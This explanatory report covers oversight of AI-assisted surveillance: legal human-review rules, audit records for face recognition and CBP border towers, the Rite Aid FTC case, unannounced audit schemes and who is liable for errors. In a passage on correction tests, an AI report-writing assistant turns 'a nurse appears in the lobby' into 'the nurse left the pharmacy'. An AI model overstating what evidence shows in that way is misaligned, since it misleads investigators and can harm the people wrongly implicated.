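Mainland China's written rules resemble Europe's. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse a decision made only by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights. A revised law on administrative penalties, in force since July 2021, also requires officials to review what a camera or other automatic device has recorded before using it as evidence for a fine. Chinese law therefore requires a human check before officials issue an ordinary traffic fine, whereas European countries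 may leave that check until the driver appeals.

These laws came after the detentions in Xinjiang and probably would not have prevented them. Officials there reviewed people the platform had flagged, then sent many of them to camps without a trial. Requiring a person to decide gives little protection when the government has told that person what to decide, or when no independent court can overrule the decision.

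In India, police use of AI-assisted face matching at a Delhi protest has led to a legal dispute over privacy and proportionality, Eurasia Review reports. India's Supreme Court recognized privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and the state can limit it only through a law that serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The dispute is therefore first about whether police may match protesters' faces at all, but the standard for accepting a match also matters. In 2022 Delhi police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that they treated similarity above 80 per cent as a positive result. An 80 per cent similarity score doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance that the match is correct, so it can't replace a person's check.

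### Why the Pentagon's weapons directive does not cover surveillance

People debating autonomous surveillance sometimes cite Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

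The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a military drone that only finds and follows a truck, no matter how little its operator does. If the department adds a missile and lets the software choose when to fire, the same tracking becomes part of a weapon and the directive applies. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to CBP or the police.

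An American system that only recommends people as targets, as Israeli officers said Lavender does, might not count as a weapon under the directive. The law of war would still require commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, but it sets no minimum time for doing so. The EU's AI Act does not set one either, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

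## Audits, records and responsibility for errors

A law that requires a person to check a machine's findings does little unless somebody can tell whether the checks happen and work. A supervisor could ask the people who watched the screens what they had seen, but when software does the watching, an investigator has to rely on records, and the agency under investigation usually decides which ones to keep.

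### The records an outsider would need

Suppose a bus station uses face recognition to alert guards to people it has banned, and an outside auditor wants to know how well the system works. She would need the records in this table, because she could learn little from the yearly number of alerts.

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every alert, with its picture, its score and the threshold at the time | Which pictures cause mistakes, and what a different threshold would have changed |
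| The reviewer's decision and the time it took | Whether reviewers reject false alerts, and whether they have time to |
| The outcome | Whether the guards found the right person, and what they did |
| A sample of footage that set off no alert | How often the software misses someone |
| Each camera's working hours and software updates | Whether a quiet night was really quiet, and whether an update caused new errors |

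The records are most useful when the auditor can link each alert's score to its outcome. Suppose 30 of the year's 40 false alerts scored between 0.64 and 0.66, but only two of the 60 correct ones did. Raising the threshold to 0.66 would have prevented three-quarters of the false alerts, but also two correct ones. The auditor could not work this out from the scores or the outcomes alone.

Outcomes are often the weakest part of the record because busy people have to enter them. GAO found in 2017 that CBP's data on when surveillance technology led to an apprehension was unreliable, and agents say recording this information remains a low priority, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers*.

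### What alert logs leave out

A log of alerts cannot show missed detections, because it contains only what the software reported. Suppose two border towers each log 40 alerts in a week, and agents confirm that every alert was a person. The two logs would look the same even if 50 people walked past the first tower and 400 past the second, in which case the first detected 80 per cent of them and the second 10 per cent.

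A broken tower also produces the same empty log as a working tower on a quiet night, and Reason (2024) reported that almost a third of one of CBP's older camera networks was not working.

Auditors can find some misses by checking footage that set off no alert, but a purely random sample is inefficient. Thirty days of video from one tower contains 43,200 one-minute clips. If 20 of them show a person the software missed, a random sample of 1,000 clips will probably include none of them. Auditors would find more by sampling clips where mistakes are likely, such as those in which radar detected movement and the software classified it as an animal. If 2,000 clips fit that description and included 15 of the 20 misses, a random sample of 500 of them would contain about four misses.

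That sample would still leave out anyone the radar missed. To estimate how many people it missed, the auditor needs evidence that does not come from the tower. If agents on patrol find the footprints of 50 groups and the tower's log contains 30 of them, the tower probably detects about 60 per cent of groups. The true figure may be lower, because people who leave clear footprints in open ground are also easier for a tower to detect.

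An auditor would have to choose her sample quickly, because CBP typically deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Storing the sample would be fairly easy, since 1,000 one-minute clips at four megabits a second take up about 30 gigabytes, less than a day of continuous video. Privacy is a bigger problem because many clips would show local people in their daily lives. The auditor should therefore delete the clips once she has counted the errors.

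### What GAO found at CBP

The main federal audit of privacy at the towers, GAO's *DHS Could Better Address Bias Risk and Enhance Privacy Protections* (2024), examined instructions to staff rather than the towers' accuracy. Auditors reviewed the policies of CBP and two other agencies for using surveillance technology, looking for six privacy protections: limits on what data staff collect, what they use it for, whom they share it with and how long they keep it, and rules for securing the data and checking that staff comply.

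CBP's policy for ordinary body-worn cameras addressed all six protections. Its policies for surveillance towers, tethered balloons and ground sensors addressed none, as EFF noted, citing a chart in the audit. GAO used a generous standard, counting a protection if a policy discussed it to any degree or referred to a general policy that did. An agent who wanted to know how long to keep a tower recording would not have found the answer in the tower policy, but the finding does not establish that anyone misused tower footage.

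CBP replied that its published privacy impact assessments cover these protections. GAO did not accept this, because the assessments are written for the public and may omit details that the agencies consider too sensitive. One assessment can also cover several technologies without naming each one. GAO has the better argument, since an agent needs to know what to do with a particular camera.

Even a perfect score would give little information about false alerts, because GAO did not assess two of the department's privacy principles: data quality (whether information is accurate) and individual participation (whether people can see and correct what an agency holds about them). GAO considered them outside the scope of its review or not directly applicable to law enforcement.

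CBP agreed to fix its policies and expected to finish by November 2025. GAO's status list for the audit shows that recommendation and the other four as open, but the list's latest dated updates are from June 2025, before CBP's deadline. GAO also keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed what the agency did, so CBP may have fixed its policies without the list showing it.

Two of the other recommendations were for the DHS civil rights office to assess surveillance technology for bias. In June 2025 DHS asked GAO to close both because it had sent layoff notices to the office's staff. GAO refused, noting that the law provides for an officer to lead the office. The office was already a weak check on surveillance. Its officials had told GAO that they didn't know all the technologies in use and had not carried out a full civil rights assessment in a decade.

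By May 2026, DHS had restored at least one part of the purchasing oversight office it dissolved in 2025, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026).

An audit can also find harm that alert logs don't record. Chicago's inspector general examined police use of ShotSpotter gunshot sensors and found that some officers cited an area's frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there, though that person might never have set off an alert.

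### The case against Rite Aid

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 it settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had failed to protect customers from the system's mistakes. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

The watchlist contained tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees who believed them followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. According to Eurasia Review's account of the complaint, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones.

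According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, ask either supplier whether it had done so, or track how often matches were wrong. A later version let employees report a "bad match", and the company required them to do so but did not make sure they did.

Some errors were visible in the alerts themselves. The system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the United States, and matched customers with people whose pictures came from stores thousands of miles away. An auditor could have found such alerts by comparing their times and locations, without watching any video.

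The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. If it later used a biometric security system, it would have to tell people when it put them on a watchlist and when it acted against them because of an alert. It would also have to investigate complaints and answer them in writing. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the company would need a monitoring programme to address the risks.

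These requirements would have exposed many of the false matches, because customers who know why a guard has stopped them can explain that they are someone else. But the settlement came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will learn how well the safeguards would have worked there. And because the FTC regulates businesses, it could not bring the same case against a police force or CBP.

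### Unannounced audits of street cameras

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a system of spot checks designed by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Before the AI's output can leave the city's system, the operator must declare which cameras it comes from, what period it covers and what it is for. An independent body called the Recorder, which cannot see the output itself, checks the declaration against the law and logs its decision in a record that is hard to alter.

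An operator could therefore claim to be looking for a missing child and use the output for something else. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator actually released. Fujii argues that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If *p* is the chance that an audit catches a false declaration, *S* the penalty and *B* the benefit, then

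*p* × *S* > *B*.

To deter a false declaration that brings a benefit worth $10,000, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 if auditors caught 2 per cent of false declarations, but only $50,000 if they caught 20 per cent. A fine on a city may not deter the official who made the declaration, since taxpayers would pay it. Fujii's scheme includes criminal liability and a log that records which operator was responsible.

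The audits would not detect an operator who bypassed the system, and Fujii acknowledges that the Recorder could come under the influence of the operators it oversees. The system would also enforce a discriminatory rule as written. Because the audits check whether operators are honest about their purpose, a truthful request could pass even if it returned a picture of the wrong person.

The audits would also not show whether people had begun to avoid the streets. In an earlier experiment, Fujii mounted 11 cameras on streetlight poles and told the 2,218 households nearby about them. The residents' opinions were favourable, but nobody checked whether they had changed their habits. Fujii now proposes anonymous surveys to find out.

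### Trials, corrections and published figures

Eurasia Review proposes testing a tracking system from the first camera to the final report, in the building where it will operate. Volunteers would walk known routes among people in similar uniforms, in changing light and with some cameras switched off. The testers would count false joins and broken routes separately, and check whether the software reports when it has lost someone.

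Because the testers know where everyone went, such a trial can reveal both kinds of error, which an alert log cannot. The trial has to be large, because even if 200 test journeys produced no false joins, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a hospital with 2,000 journeys a day might get 30 false routes a day. The hospital would also need to repeat the trial after a major software update.

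In a second test from the same proposal, a reviewer deliberately rejects a plausible but wrong link, and the system passes only if the correction reaches every alert, report and searchable record that repeated the claim. Such corrections matter more when an AI assistant writes the reports, because it may turn "a nurse appears in the lobby" into "the nurse left the pharmacy". The test would catch surviving copies of a known mistake, but not mistakes nobody has noticed or copies outside the system, such as the screenshot that the principal in Baltimore County sent to a police officer.

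Publishing alert figures is the cheapest of these measures. Anyone can use London's log to calculate what share of alerts the police classify as false and see if that share rises. But readers have to trust the police to classify each alert correctly, and the figures do not include people the cameras missed. An independent auditor could check a sample of the classifications and publish how many were wrong.

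### Ending the tower programme

Representative Delia Ramirez's proposed Reimagining Safety Act would go further than an audit by ending CBP's southern border tower programme. The bill is part of a plan to replace DHS with a Department of Community Safety and move some of DHS's functions to other agencies, according to *Illinois Democrat to Introduce Bill Ending Southern Border Surveillance Tower Program*. Her office had not released the bill's text when that summary appeared on 23 September 2026.

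Ending the programme would stop the towers' false alerts and their surveillance of people who live near the border, along with any detections and rescues they make possible. It would not explain why people died near the towers, and the reasons could be harder to discover if CBP discarded the records. A bill to remove the towers should therefore require the agency to preserve its alert logs first.

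The history of border surveillance suggests that CBP might replace a closed programme with a new one. DHS cancelled an earlier network, SBInet, in 2011, and CBP later built the towers it has now. EFF's Dave Maass told Reason that the agency repeatedly launches a programme under a new name, and auditors find it wasteful a few years later. His account supports a general condition on funding, such as requiring CBP to publish results before it buys more towers of any kind. That seems better than closing the programme immediately, since an audit could show whether some towers work well enough to keep.

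Another bill in Congress would cut off federal money for number-plate readers and biometric cameras. Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems* reports that cities could still pay for the cameras with their own money. The bill exempts cameras within a mile of the border that CBP or its police partners use mainly for border security. Flock opposes the bill and asks Congress to legislate for safeguards and oversight instead.

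### Reasons for automation and secrecy

Agencies have a good reason to automate monitoring, because people do it badly and there are too few of them. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that in 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras that anyone could watch online. The audience steadily dwindled because watching miles of empty border was dull. The article also reports that DHS staffing has not kept up with its growing number of cameras and sensors. CBP's commissioner says the technology makes the best use of the agency's agents, and General Dynamics designed its new towers partly to reduce operators' workload, according to Hannam (2026), in *Autonomous Surveillance Towers Launched Utilizing Edge AI & Machine Learning*.

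A shortage of staff is a weaker reason for not checking the software than for not watching every tower continuously. Watching ten minutes of footage in which the software reported nothing, from each of CBP's 803 towers every day, would take about 134 hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts. Continuous watching would take about 96 shifts a day, even if each person could follow 25 screens.

Agencies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If CBP published how many people each tower missed, smugglers would know which towers were easiest to get past. Vendors may reasonably want to hide their code from competitors. But neither reason justifies withholding a border-wide error rate, and CBP could give GAO the figures for each tower in confidence.

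### Who answers for an error

Suppose guards at the bus station search the wrong woman. The vendor says the station set the threshold too low, the station says a trained guard approved the match, the guard says she had ten seconds and a blurred picture, and all three may be telling the truth.

Federal agencies have also placed responsibility on outside organizations. Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020) reports that after hackers obtained biometric data from a CBP subcontractor, CBP said the main issue was that the subcontractor had broken its contract, and disputed the central finding of a critical report by the DHS inspector general. The Secret Service told GAO that when another organization runs a surveillance system, that organization is responsible for following the privacy principles. GAO answered that a federal agency remains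 responsible for how its own employees use the system.

Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The vendor should answer for accuracy under the conditions it advertised, the station for the watchlist, the threshold and the staffing, and the guard for how carefully she used the time and evidence she had. Records can help investigators tell these failures apart. If the log includes the picture, the threshold and the ten seconds the guard had to decide, they can see that the station gave her an almost impossible job.

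The woman they searched should not have to work all this out before anyone compensates her. The station chose to use the system, so it should compensate her first and then recover the cost from the vendor if the software was at fault. The FTC took a similar approach with Rite Aid, bringing its case against the retailer and treating the failure to ask suppliers about accuracy as one of the retailer's faults.

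### Contesting an unknown alert

A right to challenge an alert doesn't help someone who never learns of it, such as a driver stopped over an air freshener after Border Patrol software flagged the journey. EPIC's *GAO Report Addresses DHS Unchecked Surveillance of Americans in Public Without Warrants* lists notice and redress among the privacy principles that federal agencies are supposed to follow. Immediate notice could warn a real smuggler, so an agency could tell the driver after the investigation ends, or after a fixed period unless a judge allows a delay. If the driver faces charges, the defence should learn about the alert before trial.

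Notifying people that they were flagged is harder when the agency does not know who they are. If a border tower wrongly flags a hiker as someone crossing illegally, the agency has no name or address for the hiker, and if a face recognition camera wrongly matches a passer-by to a watchlist, the agency has only the name of the person on the list. To notify these people, the agency would first have to identify them, which would intrude on them further. If an officer stops them, the officer can explain why and give them a reference number for a complaint. If nobody stops them, an independent auditor who samples the alerts is probably the only person who can object on their behalf.
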